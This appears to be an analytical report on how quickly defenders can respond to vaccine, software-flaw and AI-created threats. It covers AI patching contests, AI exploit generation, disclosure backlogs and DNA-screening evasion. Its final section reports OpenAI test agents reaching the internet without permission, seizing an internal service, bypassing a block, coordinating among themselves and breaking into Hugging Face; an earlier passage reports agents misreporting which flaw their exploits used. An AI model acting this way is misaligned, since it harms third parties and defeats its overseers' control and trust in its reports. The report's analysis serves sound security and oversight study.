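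The largest time savings companies report are in paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects their claims about AI tools that draft trial reports and regulatory documents. Merck says a reviewed first draft now takes 80 hours instead of 180, and Novo Nordisk says one kind of document takes ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures. A trial report normally takes about four weeks to write, but about 83 days pass between closing the trial's database and final approval of the report, so much of the delay comes from review and approval. The tools may save even less time in an emergency. In 2020, before they existed, Moderna went from its first phase 3 results to US authorisation in 32 days.

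Computing has so far helped manufacturing mainly by producing designs that are easier to make or work at lower doses. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu and their colleagues described an algorithm that took 11 minutes to find a more stable messenger RNA for the coronavirus's spike protein. In mice, their best design produced up to 128 times as many antibodies as a conventional one. If even a small part of that gain carried over to people, a factory could protect many more of them with the same output. The Livermore team measured yields for 230 of its redesigned antibodies. About three-quarters had higher yields in cells than the original, and the best yielded almost 80 per cent more. The team had not designed them for higher yields, and small laboratory batches don't always predict what a factory will produce.

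Steven Zeichner of the University of Virginia uses AlphaFold to check designs for vaccines made from killed bacteria. In Technology Networks' *AI-Driven Platform Enables Ultra-Fast, Affordable Vaccine Development*, he estimates that he could have a new vaccine ready for testing in three weeks. The tests would then take months. He also expects that existing factories could make the vaccine for less than a dollar a dose and that it would keep in an ordinary refrigerator. If he is right, these advantages would save far more time in production and distribution than the software saves in design.

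## Experiments in finding and repairing software flaws automatically

Faster computing should help defenders most with software, because patches, unlike vaccines, don't need trial volunteers or factories. If it can't speed up the whole response to software flaws, it is unlikely to do so for vaccines.

### The find-and-repair loop

An automatic repair system first looks for a possible flaw, either by having an AI model read the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. It then proves that the flaw is real, usually by producing an input that triggers it every time. Next it writes a patch and runs the patched program to check that the input no longer triggers the flaw and that the rest of the program still works. If the check fails, the system tries another patch.

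The final check can miss an incomplete repair. Suppose a program crashes when it opens a picture file that gives a negative width. A patch might reject such files when a user opens them from a menu but leave the faulty calculation in place for files that arrive by email. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch can pass every common automatic check and still leave the underlying defect within an attacker's reach. An expert can usually tell whether a patch has fixed the defect, but only after working out what caused it, which takes a long time.

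*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a somewhat stricter check. The attack has to work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again once the patch is removed, so it's unlikely that anything other than the patch stopped it. An AI system wrote patches for 23 flaws, typically changing about eight lines, and all 23 passed. But 12 of the flaws came from practice exercises, and the researchers relied on the AI system's own record of the results. They don't claim that the patches were correct in general or that a project's maintainers would accept them.

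### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the agency behind the 60-day antibody goal, held the first large test of this loop in August 2016. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack the copies their opponents were running and protect their own, without human help. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million, then came last in a contest against human teams.

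The organisers had written the programs specially for a simplified operating system that nobody used for real work. Installing a patch took a program out of service for a round, so the machines, like people who run real systems, had to decide whether each fix was worth the interruption.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave teams access to large language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 projects. The organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. They gave more points for patches than for proofs that a flaw existed, and took points away for slow or inaccurate work.

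The table combines the semifinal counts from DARPA (2024) with the final results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

CyberScoop gave lower figures for the final, 77 and 61 per cent, because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. DARPA's corrected page also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all the planted flaws. The teams patched 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found.

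The improvement over one year was large, but not all of it came from better AI. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed. The final had no such rule, which helped teams that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA's other well-known figure, $152, is the average cost per successful task, not per repaired flaw. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking these together, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws patched (43 planted and 11 real). That includes unsuccessful searches and repairs of the same flaw by several teams, so a single efficient system should cost less per flaw.

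The seven teams also left most of their combined $945,000 budget unspent. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI model credits, so a lack of money for computing evidently wasn't the main obstacle to patching the remaining 20 planted flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, reports spending just $181 per point with a system designed to avoid the most expensive models.

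The teams patched 11 of the 12 real flaws they found in Java programs but none of the six they found in C programs, although they had done about equally well on planted flaws in both languages. At the rate they repaired planted C flaws, they would have fixed about five of the six. Six is a small sample, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that success on planted flaws doesn't always carry over to real ones.

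### Patches that pass the tests but don't fix the flaw

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested AI patching on six serious and complicated flaws in real software. They used one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.

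Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, reports that only 26 per cent of the AI-written patches fixed the flaw without adding a new one or changing the program's behaviour. Another 54 per cent left the flaw unresolved, added a new one, or both. The remaining 20 per cent presumably fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour. The models often added a check that satisfied the tests without dealing with the cause.

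A later review by Trail of Bits found problems with the experiment. Some instructions told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and Mierczuk and colleagues left the models on their default reasoning settings when higher ones were available. The researchers had varied the instructions on purpose, to imitate developers who give incomplete or mistaken information. Excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 per cent) blocked the attack supplied with the flaw.

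Blocking one attack is the simplest of the automatic checks, so at most 86 per cent of the patches were good. If both percentages applied to the same patches, about 60 per cent would have stopped the attack but failed the full standard. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of patches aren't identical. Both companies also have an interest in the results, since 1Password was launching a new research team and Trail of Bits builds automatic patching systems.

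The 26 per cent applies only to complicated flaws, whose fixes involve several files or functions. Many serious flaws are much simpler to repair. Hackaday describes a case in which changing four lines of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest published test of finding and exploiting flaws automatically also used the Linux kernel, which runs on Android phones, supercomputers and much of the cloud. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI had a group of AI agents search the kernel for flaws, using a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports 948 flaws for which the agents produced both a working exploit and a proposed patch, at a computing cost of about $1.2 million.

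Each of these flaws lets someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it, so an outsider would first need another way in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents chose about 7 per cent of the code to examine and found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. They reproduced 1,724 of these in 30 hours and built 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI then grouped the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948.

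The agents' claims weren't fully reliable. In an earlier run they reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check, and its researchers also review every exploit and patch before sending a report.

By the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws already had fixes in the main version of Linux, 43 had fixes in preparation, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Together these make up 43 per cent of the total. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) says the Linux developers had made this progress on their own. Different searchers were evidently finding many of the same flaws, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers have less of an advantage when this happens. But it also means that an attacker with a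 similar AI system could probably find many of the flaws that were still unfixed.

The other patches were still proposals, so "a thousand fewer paths" described what OpenAI hoped for. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* described the report as reading partly like marketing for the unnamed model. Outsiders can't repeat the test until they have access to the model, though Linux developers can check the individual flaws and patches as they arrive.

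*ExploitGym*, a test of older models, gave attackers less to work with. Researchers gave AI agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and asked for working exploits. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exploited 157 and 120 of them. OpenAI's agents could concentrate on the most promising flaws, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

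### An attack 51 minutes after the patch

Publishing a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows them where the flaw was. In May 2026 the developers of Drupal, a system for building websites, announced that a critical fix was coming. The security company Miggo used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to watch for the change and build an attack from it. Miggo's co-founder Itai Goldman reports in SC Media that the attack worked 51 minutes after the patch appeared. For the React2Shell flaw, a working exploit took about 30 hours to circulate.

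Claude got stuck at one point and a researcher had to step in. The team had also prepared before the patch came out, so the 51 minutes don't include all of the work. Goldman thinks an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days, but nobody tested this, and his company sells security products.

Anthropic has tested its Claude Mythos Preview model on a larger set of patches. Given 18 patches for part of the Firefox browser, the model produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. The first took less than an hour, and the corrected code for that flaw had been public for 18 days before Firefox users received the update. In a second test, the model reproduced 18 of 21 flaws in Windows in under six hours for about $2,200, without access to the source code.

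A well-prepared defender can be just as quick. In Bizcommunity's *Good architecture, not good vibes*, the South African web agency Rogerwilco claims it secured 21 client sites on the evening of what seems to be the same Drupal release, handling each patch within 45 minutes. The agency knew in advance when the patch would arrive and credits its established procedures for the speed.

### What each part costs

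The table compares costs per flaw. Enter.co's *OpenAI* gives the July figures, from a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model produced 166 exploits for $513,690. The human estimate of 6 to 40 hours comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*, and I assumed a wage of $100 an hour.

| Work | Approximate cost per flaw | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | $6,600 | Finding and patching, including failed attempts |
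| OpenAI on Linux, July 2026 | $3,100 | Finding a flaw and building an exploit |
| OpenAI on Linux, October 2026 | $1,280 | Finding a flaw, building an exploit and drafting a patch |
| Anthropic on Windows, 2026 | $120 | Reproducing a flaw from its patch, without a full attack |
| Human engineer | $600 to $4,000 | Repairing a flaw |

OpenAI's cost per exploit fell by almost 60 per cent in three months, even though developers had fixed many flaws in the meantime. An attacker would not need a million dollars to produce exploits. In a smaller test on a version of Linux with extra protection, OpenAI's agents produced 21 for $32,936.

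The computing costs don't include paying people to check the patches. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complicated patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If reviewing each of OpenAI's 948 patches took 6 hours, it would take one engineer about three years and cost $570,000. At 40 hours each, it would cost $3.8 million, three times the computing bill. Simple patches should take far less time, but several years of review is still much longer than 30 hours of computing. Attackers don't need this review because they only need the exploit to work.

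A company can hire more reviewers for its own software. OpenAI still mobilised more than 250 people when it used its latest models to find and fix flaws in its own systems, according to the company's *The defender’s window is closing*.

### Planted flaws and real software

Competition organisers plant flaws in software so they can count the ones teams miss. Nobody can count the missed flaws in real software, because the total is unknown. OpenAI's October run found more than five times as many exploitable flaws as its July run, so the July run had clearly missed many. Vitalik Buterin hopes that developers will find nearly every flaw before release. That may still happen, but a search that stops finding flaws may have reached the limits of the model rather than found every flaw.

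The AI Cyber Challenge was also easier than ordinary maintenance in some ways. Organisers supplied entry points for testing each program, and did not score five projects because those projects lacked them. They judged patches by running them against the teams' proofs of the flaws and checking that the program still worked. No customer depended on the patched programs, so a fix that slowed one down or broke another company's product might not have lowered the team's score.

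The judges had also agreed to examine everything they received, but volunteer maintainers have not. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped accepting security reports in July 2026 because its maintainers needed a rest.

Companies can spare maintainers much of this work by checking reports first. In November 2026, Microsoft and GitHub used AI to search six open-source projects and found 9,791 possible flaws. After removing duplicates and having specialists check the rest, they sent the maintainers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. The maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws by 15 November.

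AI may eventually reduce the maintainers' workload too. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* describes one part of the Linux kernel where AI-written fixes have begun to arrive faster than AI-written bug reports. Torvalds, who leads the project, saw this as a sign that the trend might be reversing, though he thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point.

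## How long software flaws stay open in practice

A patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. On 25 January 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer began attacking servers that ran Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but many servers, including some of Microsoft's own, still didn't have it. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes Slammer had infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet, at least 75,000 of them. It put thousands of cash machines out of service and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

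The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 14 March. A month after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the flaw that a US intelligence agency had apparently developed. On 12 May, attackers used the exploit to encrypt files on more than 200,000 computers and demand payment. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of their infected computers ran Windows 7, and the patch for that version had been available for 59 days.

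Microsoft had finished each patch long before the attack. Writing the patches faster would have helped only if operators had used the extra time to install them.

### Three clocks

How long people are at risk from a flaw depends on the time from disclosure to patch, from patch to installation, and from disclosure to first attack. For patch times, "disclosure" usually means the finder privately telling the developer, while for attack times it means the flaw becoming public.

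| Clock | Recent figures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure to patch | Two weeks on average for serious flaws that Anthropic's model found (May 2026) | Flaws that nobody had fixed yet |
| Patch to installation | Median of 32 days for firewalls and similar devices (2025), about three months for exploited flaws (2026) | Often, machines that nobody ever patches |
| Public disclosure to first attack | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) | The roughly 99 per cent of flaws with no known attack |

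The two-week average comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's programme for finding flaws with AI. The average makes patching look faster than it is, because developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and the slowest repairs were not yet finished.

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in devices that connect their networks to the internet during the year, taking a median of 32 days. The 2024 edition covered a broader set of flaws, those that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these, and about 8 per cent were still open after a year. In October 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.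 These samples differ too much to show whether patching is getting slower.

Attackers seem to be exploiting flaws faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports figures from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Among flaws with a confirmed attack, the median time from publication to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Attackers had used about 23 per cent of these flaws on or before the day of publication. The real times may be shorter, because someone has to notice an attack before it can be confirmed.

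Suppose operators patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every 55 days. After 80 days, about 36 per cent are still vulnerable. If better tools let operators patch twice as fast, only 13 per cent would be. But if attacks begin after four days, patching twice as fast reduces the vulnerable share only from 95 to 90 per cent. Modestly faster patching can therefore prevent a lot of harm from the typical attack but little from the quickest ones.

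### Google's count of published and exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws published between January 2025 and August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the main results. Monthly additions to the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws published that year. But attackers used 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

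Much of the increase in attacks may simply reflect the larger number of published flaws. The CVE list gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, of which about 0.26 per cent were exploited. The 2026 share will probably rise a little, since attackers had hardly any time to use flaws published in August. The share also depends on the source, as VulnCheck's figure for all flaws is roughly 1.3 per cent, more than five times Google's.

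Attackers used an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Google data reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers use before a patch is public, rose from 8 a month to 11, with 22 in August. The number of flaws attacked after a patch was public therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Operators could have prevented many of these attacks by installing the patch sooner.

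Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to work out exploits from patches (Greig, 2026, *Google*), though the experiments with Drupal and Firefox show that current models can do it. The monthly numbers are also small, and the researchers acknowledge that one attack campaign or a large batch of disclosures from one vendor can easily affect the figures (ITPro, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing*).

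When defenders use AI to find flaws, publishing those flaws can also help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-management software. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of publication, and five more within a week. Publishing it left customers very little time to respond, though it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because an attacker might otherwise have found the flaw first.

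Google advises organisations to stop trying to patch everything and to use information about attackers to decide what to fix first. Google sells that kind of information, but the advice is reasonable when attackers use so few flaws. Following it can't protect the first victims of a flaw that attackers use before it becomes public.

### Project Glasswing from May to November

Project Glasswing provides unusually detailed figures on what happens after AI finds a flaw. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects.

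By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) uses "disclosed" to mean reported to the maintainers, not made public. The partners had meanwhile found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but Anthropic did not give the total number fixed.

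In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the figures and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle.

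Anthropic published much larger numbers in October. CNA reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source search had found 5,500 by October. Anthropic believed the true impact was at least five times higher because its survey covered only some of the partners. CNA does not report how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners had repaired, which would be a better measure of how much safer their software had become.

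Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gave a much bleaker account on 9 November. Garrity counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. But Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November, showed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported to maintainers. Both sets of figures come from the 2 November update, and the table shows what each number counts.

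| Number | What it counts | Whose software |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Verified flaws, from a survey of partners | Mainly the partners' own |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws, most of them unchecked | Open source |
| 6,009 | Flaws that outside security firms confirmed | Open source |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers, some unchecked | Open source |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | Open source |
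| 217 | Flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | Open source |

The ledger lists findings in coded form, and Anthropic adds the details of each one after its disclosure period ends. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are part of the 629. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6 per cent, but that counts thousands of possible flaws as failures even though no maintainer has heard of them. Dividing 629 by 5,087 gives 12 per cent, which is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping.

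Even 12 per cent is low, and the 90-day period Anthropic cites no longer explains it for the early reports. If all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of the flaws reported by that date would still have been open more than five months later. The real share was probably higher, since maintainers must have fixed some later reports too. It could also be lower, because Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals and may have missed some unannounced fixes.

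Garrity also argues that the findings themselves are unimpressive. He traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and attackers had used only two of those flaws. The share attacked is well below VulnCheck's rate for flaws in general. But defenders would also hope to see a low rate if they were finding flaws before attackers did, so it doesn't show that the search was useless.

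His argument about duplicates is weaker. The ledger had 1,654 duplicates, which he took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of the company's own findings. They may have wasted reviewers' time, but they don't show that outsiders found or fixed the flaws first.

Anthropic thinks that flaws have become easy to find and that the speed of repair is now limited by the people who fix them. It points to companies that used its scanning product, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they could change their own code without waiting for volunteers. Anthropic also claims to have fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These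 figures may include many simple problems, but they support the idea that owning the code makes repairs much faster.

Anthropic, VulnCheck and Cornelißen agree that many maintainers are receiving more reports than they can handle, though all three have something to sell or promote. Anthropic sells a scanner, VulnCheck sells data on which flaws deserve attention, and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service.

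### Where reports get stuck

Based on figures from Anthropic's dashboard, its models identified about 91 possible flaws a day between 22 May and 2 November. Outside security firms reviewed about 27 a day, and Anthropic sent roughly 13 a day to maintainers without outside review. By the backlog formula, the number of findings neither reviewed nor sent grew by about 50 a day. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three.

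The outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". The firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed if someone has already reported it or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

Skipping the review shifts the work to maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November dashboard lists 3,225 such reports, after Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings. Some maintainers had evidently received many repeats. Better software might well take over the task of recognising when two reports describe the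 same flaw.

Unchecked reports can be unreliable. According to VulnCheck, the curl project's maintainers had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanner, rejecting 19 and confirming six as minor flaws. This doesn't contradict the 94.2 per cent, which covers only findings that the outside firms had reviewed, and curl may be harder to find flaws in than most programs.

Exaggerated severity ratings make it harder for maintainers to choose what to fix first, because too many flaws look urgent. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

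Checking reports carefully before sending them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen says his service checked and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The sample is tiny and he is describing his own work, but Microsoft and GitHub had a similar experience when they checked their reports first.

Volunteers still need time to design and test each fix, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. Its maintainers no longer have to handle these reports privately, but attackers can read them as soon as the maintainers do.

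### From 90 days to 30

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the developer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* describes how Anthropic will shorten this deadline for reports sent from 1 January 2027, giving developers 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using will stay the same.

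Anthropic's main reason is that other people with AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret gives less protection. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each month of finding a given flaw. Keeping it secret for 90 days instead of 30 raises the risk of discovery from 1 to about 3 per cent, which may be acceptable in return for two more months to repair it. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the risk rises from 20 to 49 per cent. OpenAI's search of Linux turned up many flaws that other people had already found, which suggests that the monthly chance may be closer to 20 per cent than to 1 per cent for some software.

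A shorter deadline reduces harm only if developers work faster in response. Anthropic already holds serious reports that have passed the 90-day deadline, and has given those maintainers 30 more days. It will include a proposed patch where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It will also allow more time for software that is hard to update and for flaws in internet standards, which many organisations have to change together. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

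Operators will also have less time to install a patch before Anthropic publishes the flaw's full technical details, which it will do 30 days after the patch appears instead of 45. By Verizon's figures, fewer than half of organisations would have finished installing the patch within 30 days. But the extra 15 days may not have protected them much, because attackers can increasingly work out the flaw from the patch itself.

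### Organisations that patch slowly

A median doesn't show how long the slowest organisations take to install a patch, and those organisations are the most at risk. A worm like Slammer tries addresses all over the internet, so it finds them without anyone having to look for them. If 8 per cent of organisations still haven't installed a patch after a year, attackers can keep profiting from the flaw.

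Some organisations don't know they have the faulty software. Log4j, a small component that records what a program is doing, turned out in December 2021 to have a flaw that let attackers take over servers. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often without their users' knowledge. Three years later, the security company Sonatype found that about 13 per cent of new Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, so developers were still adding the flaw to systems.

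Other operators know about the patch but can't install it quickly, like those running the old infrastructure that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. A hospital, for example, may need the manufacturer's approval before changing a scanner's software. AI could help some operators by listing every copy of a vulnerable component and testing the patch on a duplicate system.

Developers can also save time by releasing finished patches more often. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Oracle now releases fixes for critical security issues monthly, after many years of quarterly releases. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait for the next release falls from about 45 days to 15. This requires no extra computing power, but customers who test every release now have to test 12 times a year instead of four.

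### When an update does the damage

Web browsers and phones avoid much of this delay by updating automatically, but automatic updates can also spread a mistake quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file to help its security program recognise a new method of attack. The file had 21 fields but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows.

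CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand because they couldn't start normally. Hospitals postponed treatment, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The crashes involved no attacker, but they probably caused more disruption than most cyberattacks do.

CrowdStrike had checked the file with software that contained an error, then sent it to every customer at once. Testing it on a few ordinary Windows computers would probably have revealed the problem. If the company had first sent the file to 1 per cent of customers and stopped when their machines crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It has since started releasing such files in stages.

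How long developers can safely take to release an update in stages depends on how quickly attackers act. A day of staged release would have mattered little before WannaCry, when operators had 59 days to install the update. It would have used up most of the 30 hours before an exploit for React2Shell circulated, and Miggo's attack on Drupal was ready in 51 minutes. Developers could use more computing power to shorten the stages by testing each update on thousands of virtual machines at once, provided these resemble the computers customers use.

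## Fixes to threats that AI systems themselves created

A developer whose AI system causes harm should be able to respond faster than someone fighting a virus or a worm, because the developer can usually check records of what the system did and switch it off. OpenAI could do both when its agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. But nobody could withdraw the AI tools that researchers used in 2023 to disguise dangerous proteins, because anyone can download them.

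### Disguised proteins in DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders with software that looks for sequences resembling those of known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools can greatly change a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted shape, which largely determines its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the software would still recognise proteins altered in this way. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cited this experiment.

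The team, led by Microsoft scientists, used a computer to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening programs, according to heise online's *Study*. Some of the programs recognised redesigned sequences reliably, but others didn't, and thousands of variants got through. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they could only predict which ones would work.

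The researchers started in late 2023 and kept the problem confidential while they worked with the makers of the screening programs on updates. A little over a year later, the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reported that the updated programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after the makers had put the updates into use.

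The other 3 per cent is probably less dangerous than it sounds. Someone who ordered many variants would set off many alarms, and even one alarm should make a company look closely at the customer. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) also cites laboratory tests on harmless proteins that suggest it is hard to use current AI tools to produce a protein that still works and is different enough to escape the updated programs.

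The same 2026 study tested the four programs on short fragments of redesigned genes. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 DNA letters, the length that US guidance recommended they handle by October 2026. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers used only sequences that at least three of the four programs had already caught at full length, so the test provides little evidence about the variants that had escaped. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA.

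All four programs still rely on a sequence's resemblance to known dangers. Wittmann and colleagues expect the programs to become less effective as design tools improve, and say that programs that can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does aren't ready for use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also called predicting new dangerous proteins a significant challenge.

Nobody seems to have published how many DNA companies installed the updates, and the updates don't help companies that don't screen their orders. Still, the makers finished the repair before any known attack, which meets the strictest test of being in time. Computing was probably a small part of the work. Software can generate and check thousands of variants quickly, but the team also had to bring several companies together and agree on how to share data that might help an attacker.

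### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the set of known software flaws described earlier, to measure how well its agents could attack software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

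The table shows the main dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team noticed around this time |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Staff traced the activity to a test and let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded a shared internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
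| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Set off another alert | Began stopping the tests the same day |
| 20 July | – | Identified its own agents and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | – | Shut down the related models and stopped their training |

OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. That was 22 days after the alert on 27 June and almost eight weeks counting from May. Even five and a half hours is slow compared with the agents, which took under 13 hours at Hugging Face to go from running commands on one server to controlling parts of several clusters of machines.

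In early July, staff blocked the flaw that the agents had used to get out, but the agents found another way out in less than two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise at the time the significance of agents communicating with each other, although one of its teams had seen this in May. More computing power would not have ensured that the team's observation reached the right people.

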